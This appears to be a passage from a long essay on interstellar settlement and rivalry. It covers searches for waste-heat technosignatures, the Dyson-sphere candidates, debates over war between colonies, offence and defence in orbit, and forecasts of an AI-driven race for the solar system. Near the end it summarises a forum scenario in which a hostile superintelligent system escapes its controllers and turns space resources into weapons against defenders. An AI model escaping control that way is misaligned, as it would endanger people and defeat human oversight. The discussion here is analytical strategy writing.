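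These distances make alien competition a weak reason to hurry. If two fronts each advance towards the other at half the speed of light, starting a million years late moves the border back by 250,000 light-years. Even at the closest spacing, the late civilization would lose only about 0.4 per cent of the volume it could expect to hold.

The model does not predict whether civilizations would fight or keep the peace at their borders, and Hanson and colleagues say either could happen. Neighbouring civilizations would both have reached the border galaxies only recently, and Millidge expects wars in that situation. Farther from the border, each side would have had many millions of years to prepare its defences. In the simulations, latecomers usually begin in the gaps between older civilizations and end up with small territories, so they would have the most to fear if their neighbours chose to fight.

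The empty sky cannot confirm this model, because Hanson and colleagues already used that observation to set the expansion speed. The estimated birth rate depends on one date from one planet. Humanity's earliness is also less puzzling if planets around small stars are poorly suited to life, although Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's. If grabby civilizations change their territory only subtly, their speed cannot be inferred from the absence of discs, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.

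### Waste heat from whole galaxies

A civilization that collects starlight has to get rid of the energy after using it. A swarm of collectors at about 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, would radiate it as mid-infrared light. A heavily settled galaxy should therefore be unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared, but natural dust has the same effect.

Searches became much stronger after NASA's WISE telescope mapped the whole sky in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) showed that waste heat equal to the light of 100 billion Suns is very rare in nearby galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none that could be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Only 50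 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat.

Dusty galaxies full of young stars give off infrared and radio waves in a fairly fixed ratio, but a civilization's waste heat would add only infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used this ratio to check 93 candidate galaxies and concluded that galaxy-scale civilizations are very rare or absent nearby.

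In January 2026, Huang, Tao and Zhang concluded in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, from a sample of 19,617 galaxies, that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies turn 21 per cent or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvin. This limit is less secure than it sounds because they counted only galaxies faint enough in the infrared to rule out that much heat, which excluded about 1,000 of the sample. Any galaxy producing that much heat would be among those excluded. Most of the 1,000 are probably just dusty, but they assumed this rather than showing it.

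In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (August 2026), Curtis, Rowland and colleagues studied far fewer galaxies in more detail. They modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 galaxies from measurements in 24 wavelength bands, and tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data. It could detect swarms that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars. None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. Because the sample is so small, this result shows only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

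Other searches have tested some of the remaining possibilities. A civilization might run its machines much colder, so that their heat came out as microwaves. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by the astronomer Brian Lacki that covered about three million galaxies and found none completely enclosed by such machines. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) found that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies gives off artificial radio waves with galaxy-scale power.

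Settlers could still use a great many stars without crossing these limits. Lacki also pointed out that a few bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, while small dim stars are more numerous and last much longer. Settlers who wanted a lasting supply of energy might enclose only the dim ones. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that no dimmed galaxies have been found because galaxy-scale civilizations gather in one place instead of spreading out. The result would be explained just as well if no such civilizations exist.

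The searches are more informative about waste on the scale Olson imagined, with settlers turning matter directly into radiation. If a galaxy's stars had a total mass of 60 billion Suns and settlers converted one per cent of it over ten billion years, the galaxy would shine about 30 times as brightly as the Milky Way's stars do now. WISE would have detected this if it were common. A faster burn would be brighter but easier to miss because it would be shorter. If every galaxy had burned for a million years at some point in the last ten billion, a survey of 100,000 galaxies should find about ten burning.

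### Ten suspicious stars

The best-known candidates for star-scale swarms come from *Project Hephaistos* (2024), a search of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. It found seven small red stars whose extra infrared light matched swarms capturing roughly 7 to 17 per cent of their output. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied these seven and three similar stars. They found that the stars looked normal and showed no sign of being young, the usual explanation for so much dust.

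The explanation seems to lie behind the stars. WISE's images are blurry, so a dusty galaxy almost directly behind a star can make the star look too bright in the infrared. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven. Later observations and checks of older images strengthened the case:

| Candidate | What astronomers found |
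|---|---|
| D and E | The James Webb Space Telescope showed a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio images showed an active galaxy about five arcseconds away |
| B | A radio source at almost the same position, and a clear sign of contamination |
| C | A second object 3.6 arcseconds away |
| A | A nearby radio source, which suggests contamination |
| F, H and J | Marginal evidence of contamination |
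| I | No obvious contamination |

*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) gives the result for G, and the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, by Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), gives the results for D and E. The other entries come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, by Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026). Ren and colleagues also found no obvious contamination around D, but Webb later showed a galaxy there, so the fact that they found none around candidate I is weak evidence that it is a swarm.

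The original search team had estimated that such coincidences would be too rare to matter. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that the team applied the odds of a coincidence only to the 200,000 stars, of the five million, that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths. But some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the odds to all five million would give about 60 coincidences, though this is probably an overestimate because other tests would have removed some of them.

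### What Earth's survival proves

Wiblin concludes from Millidge's war-game that there is probably no civilization in control of a nearby galaxy, or at least none that wants to eliminate competitors. From there, a civilization could map the Earth's surface and destroy everything on it with a laser, and none has done so. He adds that an attack in the next 1,000 years is unlikely because none has come in the last billion years.

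This argument has to deal with a selection effect, since people can only find themselves on planets that nobody has destroyed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Earth has a hostile neighbour, and that such a neighbour would by now have sterilized 99 in 100 planets like ours. If we treat Earth's survival as ordinary evidence, the chance of a hostile neighbour falls to about 1 per cent. But all observers would find that their planet had survived, whether or not they had a hostile neighbour, so the chance arguably stays at 50 per cent.

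Not everyone would accept this. On the self-indication view, a person's own existence favours theories with more observers. The safe galaxy would have 100 times as many observers, which brings the chance back down to about 1 per cent.

The timing of humanity's appearance is evidence that depends less on this dispute. If attackers sterilized planets at a steady rate, most observers would have evolved early, before an attack came. Humans appeared about 4.3 billion years into Earth's 5.4-billion-year habitable period. If evolving observers took six hard steps and there were no attacks, about 75 per cent of observers would appear that late or later. If attacks came on average three times per billion years, only about 1 per cent would. A much higher rate is therefore hard to believe, and at three per billion years the chance of an attack in the next 1,000 years is about three in a million.

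This supports Wiblin's forecast, but only for attackers that would strike any living planet. An attacker that waits for signs of technology, like the lasers Stross described, would have had little reason to strike before now. Humanity has sent out strong radio signals for only about a century, so a beam fired in reply could have arrived only from within about 50 light-years, a region with roughly 2,000 stars. A billion years without an attack are therefore almost no evidence about this kind of attacker.

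### Whether silence means hiding

The sky would be silent if other civilizations were hiding from each other, as some readers of the dark forest argument infer, but also if they were very far away or did not exist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes another possibility, in which small machines spread without building anything that telescopes could detect. It favours searching for objects closer to home, for example in detailed photographs of the Moon. An old probe there would be evidence of quiet expansion, whereas another silent galaxy would not help us choose between these explanations.

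A civilization that uses a lot of energy would also find it hard to hide, because it has to release its waste heat somewhere. Every civilization would have to stay small or be destroyed soon after becoming noticeable. If the hunters themselves stayed small, they would have to find and destroy each newcomer without building anything large.

The grabby aliens model gives a further reason for doubt. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, we could expect even one to be active in the Milky Way now only if there were more than ten million quiet civilizations for every grabby one. Hiders might last longer, but even with lifetimes of 100 million years the ratio would have to be about 100,000. People who think humanity has a good chance of expanding tend to assume a much lower ratio. In a Twitter poll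 by one of the paper's authors, the median estimate of the ratio for humanity was about 2.5.

### Rivals too small to see

We can learn much less about war from the sky than about expansion or waste. The most powerful laser Millidge considers carries only about 1 per cent as much power as the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way, and its targets might look like a faint supernova, though Wiblin thinks a war between galaxies would be visible across the observable universe. Blowing up a planet like Earth takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a week, which astronomers would not notice in another galaxy. Peaceful neighbours and neighbours who fight occasionally would look much the same from here.

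Factions from a single planet are even harder to observe. They would compete first for their own star and then for a few neighbouring ones, and no survey could see this happening in another galaxy. Curtis and colleagues set a typical limit of 0.3 per cent of the starlight for their calmest galaxies. Even that would allow a galaxy with 250 billion stars to contain swarms around 750 million average stars. Thousands of civilizations could have divided their first stars peacefully or fought over them without leaving any trace we could detect.

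The sky would also show no large territories if rival factions usually destroyed one another before any of them got far from home, which would be a warning to humanity. It would look the same if civilizations hardly ever arise, and in that case its emptiness would be no evidence of how rivals from Earth are likely to behave.

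## Historical and military parallels for rivalry in space

Telescopes could not detect factions from a single planet competing for their first few stars, so the closest parallels come from Earth. States have expanded into new territory many times, and several can now destroy satellites. People who study this record disagree about whether settling space would ease or worsen rivalries that began on Earth.

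### The argument for staying home

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that a humanity living on several planets would probably be in a state of anarchy, with no authority above its separate governments, and that this anarchy would be highly prone to total war. Settlers would need to be able to move asteroids, and the same skill would let them make "planetoid bombs", which Deudney thinks could be millions of times more destructive than all nuclear weapons together. He also expects humanity to split into several species, which would add to the hostility. He wants people to give up large-scale settlement and run a space programme aimed at arms control and the security of Earth. Bowen points out in a review that the book follows Deudney's earlier work on nuclear weapons, in which he argued that the threat of extinction calls for a different way of governing the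 world.

Deudney's then-unpublished book inspired the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, to extend its argument to other stars in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*. In a summary for Nautilus magazine, Torres argues that natural selection and technological changes to bodies and brains would turn settlers into different species with different languages and religions, until some might doubt that the others were conscious. People who cannot tell what a neighbour intends arm themselves as a precaution. The neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, and arms in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can end in a Hobbesian trap.

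Hobbes proposed a government strong enough to keep order. Torres thinks no such government could work between stars. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a star some 20 light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to get back. Torres also expects deterrence to fail because, with perhaps billions of species, attackers would be as hard to identify as Branwen feared.

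### Which premises hold up

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) denies that far-future settlers would be so quarrelsome. He argues that biological evolution produced aggression and the defence of territory, and that minds that copy themselves as software would leave such habits behind. This misses much of Torres's argument, since a security dilemma can arise from fear alone. It is also in tension with Ćirković's expectation that a mind that wants to build spaceships would outcompete one that wants paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. That would be natural selection of the kind that produces Hanson's racing settlers.

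Ćirković's better objection is that people would diverge anyway, because they can alter their bodies and minds without leaving Earth. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, makes the same point and adds that remote laboratories might make dangerous experiments safer. On Earth, though, diverging groups would still trade, argue and live under some of the same laws. Distance would remove most of these ties. Ćirković is right that divergence is a poor argument against settling Mars, which is minutes away by radio, but it is a stronger argument against colonies whose nearest neighbours are years away.

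Gottlieb, a philosopher, compares each danger on Deudney's list with the risks humanity would run if it stayed on Earth:

| Deudney's danger | What he expects | Gottlieb's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | More, and more violent, war | Possibly a real problem, but unclear how much worse than staying |
| Natural threat amplification | People turn asteroids into weapons | Outposts would also catch natural asteroids sooner |
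| Restraint reversal | Settlers drop limits on dangerous technology | Settlers gain no safety from a hostile superintelligence by being far away, so they have no reason to relax |
| Hierarchy enablement | Totalitarian rule | Settlers would lose some liberties, which he doubts would cause vast suffering |
| Alien generation | New species and ideologies | Mostly happens on Earth as well |
| Monster multiplication | Unknown hazards from new technology | True to some extent |

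Deudney's claim about asteroids is partly right. NASA's DART spacecraft has already shifted an asteroid about 160 metres across, and one that size hitting the Earth at 20 kilometres per second would release as much energy as about 250 million tonnes of TNT, five times the largest bomb ever tested. But releasing a million times the energy of all nuclear weapons would take an asteroid nearly 50 kilometres across, with about 25 million times the volume of the one DART hit. Defenders with the same technology could also deflect an asteroid. With ten years' warning, changing its speed by about two centimetres per second would make it miss the Earth. An attacker could choose an asteroid already due to pass close by, and a defender who noticed late would have to push harder, so the outcome depends heavily on who is tracking asteroids.

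Torres's claim about government is harder to rebut. Gottlieb uses Kohler's (2019) estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government must be able to get a message to its farthest territory within about three months and an army there within about six. He concludes that a government could rule territory up to about six light-months from its centre. This limit is generous, because a message would take six months, twice as long as Kohler allows, and an army would have to travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, an army could cover a twentieth of a light-year in six months, which is about a hundred times Neptune's distance from the Sun but only about one per cent of the way to the nearest star.

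Ćirković compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, and says the comparison holds especially well if people live longer. But a light-speed round trip to Alpha Centauri takes 8.7 years, and people would have to live about 1,400 years for that to be the same share of their lives as six months is today. Even then, their neighbours' weapons could change completely in a decade.

Empires stationed officials and soldiers in distant provinces, whereas Torres assumes that the police must come from the capital. In the eighteenth century a letter from London took about half a year to reach India, and the East India Company's officers there fought wars of their own, sometimes against orders. An interstellar government would have to rely on similar deputies, perhaps copies of one AI system, as Shlegeris suggested for policing dangerous research, and could do little if they rebelled.

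Like Millidge, Ćirković thinks that invading another star would hardly ever be worthwhile. He argues that billions of undefended stars would make better targets, and that zealots could spread their beliefs more easily by radio than by fleet. These reasons would do little to deter a frightened neighbour that only wants to destroy. He also thinks a large technological gap between human factions is highly unlikely, if not impossible, although small early leads could grow quickly.

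Ćirković objects to Deudney's remedy because, if diversity leads to war, the same reasoning justifies suppressing diversity on Earth. He argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Keeping everyone at home would also require some authority to stop every group that could build a ship, for as long as anyone could build one. This could lead to totalitarian rule, which Deudney himself lists as a danger. Ćirković adds that a humanity that stayed home would leave the stars to aliens, though this matters less if expanding civilizations start hundreds of millions of light-years apart, as Hanson and colleagues estimate.

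Others doubt that restraint would work out better. In Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a self-declared adversary of Deudney complains that Deudney's book gives little support for its prediction that his policies would have better results. Crawford (2022), in his review of *Dark Skies*, worries that a pause of even a few centuries might miss a narrow chance to gain a foothold in the solar system, and Deudney admits that humanity's ultimate survival may depend on such a foothold. Gottlieb would favour settlement if pressed, but he has little confidence in the assumptions behind his answer.

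### Colonies, frontiers and Antarctica

The American colonies are the obvious case of settlers who grew apart from their home country. Ćirković mockingly asks whether King George would have been right to deny New Englanders representation if he had foreseen the Revolutionary War and the War of 1812. Britain and its former colonies fought twice in forty years but have been at peace since 1815.

Britain and the United States had reasons to reconcile that colonies around other stars would lack. Ships crossed the Atlantic in a month or two, so the two countries could trade, and Britain could send an army, see it fail and bring it home within a few years. Trade in goods between stars would rarely be profitable, and an order to withdraw might never reach the fleet.

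Rivalry between empires is a more worrying precedent. The Seven Years' War grew partly out of a skirmish between British and French colonial forces in the Ohio valley in 1754, and it spread to Europe, India and the Caribbean. Gottlieb expects the first space colonies to be extensions of nations on Earth, so a clash over an asteroid or a site on Mars could draw in the home countries in the same way. A clash around another star could not draw them in quickly, because light takes years to travel from there to Earth. The parallel is also imperfect because much of the land the empires fought over was inhabited, and they killed, displaced or enslaved many of the people who lived there. Nearby star systems appear to be empty, which removes one of the main causes of colonial violence.

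Open land in the American West made the quarrel over slavery worse, although a more hopeful tradition treats the frontier as a safety valve, where people who cannot get along at home can go their separate ways. Ćirković's remark about billions of undefended stars relies on a similar idea. In the West, each new state would send two senators to Washington, so North and South fought over whether settlers could bring slaves, first in Congress and then with guns in Kansas in the 1850s. The Civil War followed within a few years. There was plenty of land, but settling it would change the balance of power between people who still lived under one government.

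Rivals from Earth would be in a similar position while they competed for the solar system, because whoever took its resources could soon outgrow everyone on Earth. Colonies at other stars would be much less able to change the balance of power on Earth, because bringing their resources back would take so much time and energy. The safety valve, if it works at all, therefore probably works better for settling other stars than for settling the solar system.

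Antarctica looks like the best precedent for peace. Seven states claim parts of it, some of them overlapping, but a 1959 treaty sets the claims aside and bans military bases. Ćirković mentions the continent only in passing, asking how much people should spend on colonizing the Moon and Mars when they have never seriously colonized Antarctica. That failure helps explain the peace. Everyone in Antarctica depends on supplies from outside, and nobody has become powerful by getting there first. Self-replicating probes would need no such supplies, and whoever sent the first ones could become very powerful. If somebody built machines that could copy themselves from Antarctic rock, the treaty would come under unprecedented strain.

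### Whether attack has the advantage in orbit

Armed rivals already share Earth orbit. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that leaders overestimate how much the attacker gains there, and that this mistake drives an arms race. Townsend, a US Army officer, starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that a security dilemma is worst, or "doubly dangerous", when attack has the advantage and rivals cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

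A single satellite is very hard to defend. It follows a predictable path, and every kilogram of protection leaves less mass for its mission. Moving it out of danger may make it useless, which is what the attacker wanted. Its technology may be ten years old at launch and 25 years old when it stops working. But a constellation of similar satellites can lose one and keep working, so Townsend rates an attack on a constellation as roughly an even contest. Cutting a whole country off from space is harder still, because operators can switch a signal to another satellite within moments, and an attack on a commercial satellite may bring a neutral country into the war. Townsend gives the defender a slight advantage at that scale.

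The number of working satellites rose from about 500 in 2008 to 2,218 in December 2019, and he expected further growth to help defenders over the following decade. SpaceX's Starlink network alone has since grown to several times that size. Even so, he judged that the overall balance in 2020 was nearly even and tilted slightly towards attack, so the common belief that attackers have the advantage is exaggerated rather than completely wrong.

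*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025, in the journal *Space and Defense*) argues that attackers have the advantage in space. Defenders on land benefit from nearby supplies, hiding places and fortifications, but Kleitz argues that space is too transparent and too remote for these to help much. He also argues that the problems that usually halt an offensive on Earth are weaker there. Defence would then mean counterattacking at once, in what he calls a "parallel offensive". He accepts that this could make a first strike more tempting, but thinks that deterrence and arms control could limit the danger.

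*Offensive Dominance in Space* (Goodman, 2024) also uses prices to argue that attackers have the advantage. In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own spy satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, for between $40 million and $60 million. Goodman, a Space Force major, puts the cost ratio at one to four in the attacker's favour. He also compares the $11.9 billion price of the 24 satellites that GPS needs with a $420 radio that jammed a drone's GPS receiver at close range.

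These figures do not measure the balance as Goodman defines it, which is what an attacker must spend compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. A satellite's price differs from the cost of protecting it, and the jammer blocks GPS in one small area while the satellites serve the whole world. Goodman also calls a domain offence-dominant if attack is easier there than usual, even if defence is still easier than attack. By that definition, he and Townsend could both be right. He treats the spread of anti-satellite weapons as evidence that governments agree with him, but governments would also acquire these weapons if they wrongly believed that offence had the advantage.

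Edward Ferguson and John Klein argue in *The future of war in space is defensive* (*The Space Review*, 2016) that defence is the stronger form of war in space. They rely on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought that a prepared defender can wait for the blow and then strike back from a better position. In orbit, preparation would include spare satellites, tougher satellites, and better intelligence about rivals' intentions. Ferguson and Klein admit that the satellites in orbit at the time could not exploit the advantage. Kleitz also draws on Clausewitz but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the strength of defence came from conditions on Earth. Klein has since published a second edition of his book *Space Warfare*, and Pennington and Kanarowski (2025) note in their review that it deliberately relies on analogy. Using analogy to study wars between stars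 is likely to lead to the same kind of disagreement.

### Tests, suspicion and the debate of 2025 and 2026

China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007. The United States followed in February 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. Each country hit its own satellite on a path it knew, so the tests show that a missile can reach a satellite but are weak evidence of how an attack on a prepared rival would go. Goodman counts ten more countries that have developed military space programmes since 2007. China's test may have encouraged some of them, though launches also became much cheaper in those years.

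Satellites can arouse suspicion without destroying anything. In 2014 Russia launched three communications satellites, and a piece of what had looked like debris began to manoeuvre. In 2021 a Chinese satellite called SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite into a disposal orbit, and an American general later listed it among the threats that worried his command. America's rivals have similar fears about its X-37 space plane. In *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review of Deudney's book, Perkovich (2022) recounts that China complained in December 2021 that two Starlink satellites had flown too close to its space station. Goodman describes the alarm in Washington in 2024 over a suspected Russian nuclear satellite. Even good tracking cannot show what is inside such a satellite.

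The American debate has since moved towards weapons. In March 2025 the US Space Force published a framework for planning war in space, which the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Advantage* podcast called a significant step. Galbreath (2025), in *A Broader Look at Dynamic Space Operations*, argued that older American satellites were designed on the assumption that space would be peaceful, and that the country must learn to manoeuvre its satellites as China does. *U.S. Spacepower* (2025) proposed combining a "shield" of tougher satellites and escorts with a "sword" of counterspace weapons. In December the Mitchell Institute (2025), which campaigns for air and space power, called for offensive and defensive options against China and Russia. The Washington Times (2025) reported that month that national security officials were arguing over whether the country should have offensive weapons in orbit.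 Golden Dome, the missile shield that the US government announced in 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit, and Townsend warns that weapons built to stop missiles can also hit satellites.

This is roughly what Townsend's theory predicts, but a sensible response to real threats would look much the same. A 2026 opinion piece on the website of U.S. Space Command argues that public weapons demonstrations would not start an arms race, because secrecy causes more miscalculation than openness. The years after China's test are weak evidence against this, although the piece proposes observable demonstrations that would leave no debris. Townsend worries most about orbital weapons that could strike the ground. They would give little warning and be easy to destroy, so in a crisis each side would feel pressure to use them before losing them.

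### From orbit to other stars

Townsend's central point is that a false belief about attack and defence can start an arms race. This should apply to settlers as much as to governments. In 1914 many European generals expected attack to win quickly and learned otherwise only after the war had begun. Settlers around different stars would correct such mistakes even more slowly. States can observe a rival's anti-satellite test almost at once, but colonies 10 light-years apart would see a rival's test ten years late and might never see a full-scale one. Torres generalizes from history that defences often lag behind weapons. Settlers who left home believing this would have a reason to arm even if it turned out to be false around other stars.

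Weapons are hard to tell from tools on Earth, and the problem would probably be worse in space. A satellite that can repair another can also damage it, and a launcher built for probes can send projectiles. Neighbours 10 light-years apart who feared destruction might therefore face Jervis's doubly dangerous case, in which attack has the advantage and is hard to distinguish from defence, though those who feared only conquest would be safer.

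The military facts behind the quarrel over orbit are less useful, because neighbouring stars differ from orbit in almost every respect that matters:

| | Low Earth orbit | Settlements 10 light-years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a weapon to arrive | Minutes | About 11 years at 90 per cent of light speed |
| Longest possible warning | Minutes | About 1.1 years |
| Targets | Satellites on predictable paths | Planets on predictable paths, and habitats that can change course |
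| Defender's supplies | On the ground below | Its own star and planets |
| Attacker's supplies | On the ground below | Light-years away |
| Harm to the attacker's own surroundings | Debris that threatens its own satellites | Almost none |

Most of these differences help the defender. Goodman's theory holds that long distances and good hiding places favour defence, and Kleitz's reasons for expecting the attacker to win in orbit do not apply to a settlement with a star's power and a dark outer region to hide in. Goodman's theory also holds that firepower favours defenders because attackers have to expose themselves when they move, which is true of an invasion fleet but hardly of a relativistic projectile.

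Perkovich warns that cascading debris collisions could spoil space for everyone. A state that starts a war in orbit therefore risks its own satellites as well as its enemy's, which gives it a reason to hold back. An attacker 10 light-years away would not have this reason, because the wreckage would stay in its victim's system.

Townsend advised countries to build strong defences and spread their capabilities over many satellites. Settlers could do the same with habitats and colonies. A network can lose a tenth of its satellites without most users noticing, but people would live in the settlements, so a faction that lost a tenth of them might well retaliate.

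## Forecasts of an AI-driven race from Earth, and agreements to restrain it

War between settled stars can only happen if several factions from Earth reach other stars. Some writers who expect AI to speed up research and industry think one faction may win long before then, by taking the solar system's resources before its rivals can.

### A race for the Sun

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting one by claiming asteroids and sunlight that nobody is there to defend. Their precedent is Russia, which grew from a modest state into an empire about fifty times larger between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. It has stayed powerful through several political upheavals, largely because it kept the land. The same lead in technology would extend to other galaxies, because the Sun gives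 off enough energy in less than a minute to send a one-kilogram probe to each of the ten billion galaxies they count as reachable.

Jordan Stone, who drew up the list of dangers to a whole galaxy, divides the competition into three stages. If nobody wins one stage, the competition moves on to the next.

| Stage | What the winner controls | How it might win | Share of the long-term future that Stone thinks is decided here |
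|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | The planet's resources | The most powerful AI, or self-replicating machines | About 70 per cent |
| The Sun | The Sun's energy | Building a Dyson swarm first | About 30 per cent |
| The galaxy | Most star systems | Reaching them before anyone else | Almost none |

Stone gives the last stage so little weight because a faction that skipped the second stage would probably fail. Without a Dyson swarm, it would have to propel its ship to Alpha Centauri with rockets or a laser built near Earth. Rockets would be slow, and a rival that controlled the Sun's energy could block the laser the ship needed to brake, causing it to overshoot its target.

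In the second stage, a head start grows because the collectors power the mining that supplies more collectors. In Stone's calculations, the first faction's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If that faction began with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. That is less than two years of NASA's budget, so a large government could still catch up if it noticed by then and could build the equipment in time. If the area kept growing at its fifth-year rate, the cost of catching up after ten years would be about $1.7 trillion.

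Stone also thinks a faction might hide what it was doing. Thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on, and an asteroid-mining company could claim that its panels were only for powering its mines. He puts the chance that somebody could manage this at about 20 per cent, and doubts that it would work for long. Once several factions had collectors, each could shade the others by building closer to the Sun. At a quarter of the distance, a collector needs only a sixteenth of the area to catch the same light, so the faction whose collectors could stand the most heat might end up with all of it.

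His dates are much less certain. He expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years, but when a reader challenged the second range, he agreed that it was only his subjective opinion. The same reader calculated that a million-tonne factory that doubled every month could use up Mercury in about four years. Another commenter compared the gap between present technology and a self-copying factory in deep space to that between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. The commenter thought that developing such a factory quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme and impossible to hide.

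It is also doubtful that any faction would get a long head start. If growth is that fast, everyone with the technology will know how far a year's delay would set them back, and nobody will choose to wait. A large gap would probably require one side to have the technology years before the other.

### Whether the leader needs space at all

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), argues that the contest might be over before it left Earth. Countries today grow at roughly steady rates, so a country with eight times its neighbour's output tends to keep that ratio. Advanced AI could change this by turning output into more labour, which makes more output. Davidson models each economy as

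Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is the time elapsed and k sets the pace. The larger economy then grows faster. If two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, the smaller has grown only 2.5 times when the larger has grown tenfold, and the larger has 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent.

Trade weakens the argument. A country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the rest alone, because the others can trade among themselves and grow as one larger bloc, so it needs more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share if it led in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A coalition might hesitate to begin for fear of the precedent, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the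 same to the other 25. Davidson finds this unconvincing where a single government or a shared ideology holds the coalition together.

Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Followers can steal, buy or reverse-engineer what a leader has to discover. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, and factories in Germany would then build the new robots. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he does not know whether it would make one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they would not keep up with a country whose research had become a hundred times faster. This is a good reply if the followers have no comparable AI, but if they are only a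 few months behind, their AI systems could do the copying.

Davidson considers space as a second way for a country to pull ahead. His main uncertainty is whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. If it would get only 60 per cent, space would let an already dominant country secure its position but would not make a country dominant. He has also suggested to Stone that Earth alone leaves so much room for growth that one country could win there, in which case expanding into space would add little.

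The arithmetic supports Davidson if the smaller bloc does not catch up by copying the larger one. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so output could in principle grow about 10,000-fold before exceeding that supply. In Davidson's model, the larger bloc would by then have 99.98 per cent of the total. Waste heat would probably impose a lower limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm it by tens of degrees. But even a hundredfold rise in output would give the larger bloc 98 per cent.

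If copying keeps the great powers roughly level on Earth, however, the solar system matters a great deal, because a rival that can copy the design of a mining robot still can't copy an asteroid or an orbit that somebody else already holds. The leader might also try to keep others on the ground. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests that filling orbit with debris would be a poor way to do this, because tougher rockets could get through by carrying a large but manageable amount of extra weight. Better methods may exist, and armed forces have probably long studied how to shoot down missiles while their engines are still burning.

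### Staying at home

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that refusing to race for space might be fatal to a faction. It imagines a world with several superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). The ones that protect humanity answer to police forces, armies or companies with no interest in settling space. A hostile system escapes, uses material from space to build an enormous laser or steer an asteroid, and attacks a defender that has only Earth's resources.

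The argument assumes that no single power has taken control, the defenders stay at home, a hostile system escapes, and that system can turn what it finds into a decisive weapon. The post generalizes this into a rule that defenders must hold enough resources to beat any weapon anyone could build with the rest. If a defender needs one unit of resources for every a units an attacker uses, it must hold at least 1/(1 + a) of the total, which is half when attack and defence are evenly matched. Stone guesses that a defended Dyson swarm has about a fivefold advantage over an attacking one, which would lower the required share to a sixth. A faction that lived only on the sunlight falling on Earth would have one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

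One reader replied that the hostile system would lose early on. Since tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite, the reader argued, a projectile from Earth should easily wreck a thin, very wide laser mirror, using a small fraction of the resources it took to build the mirror. The post's author largely agreed, but answered that an attacker could build farther out.

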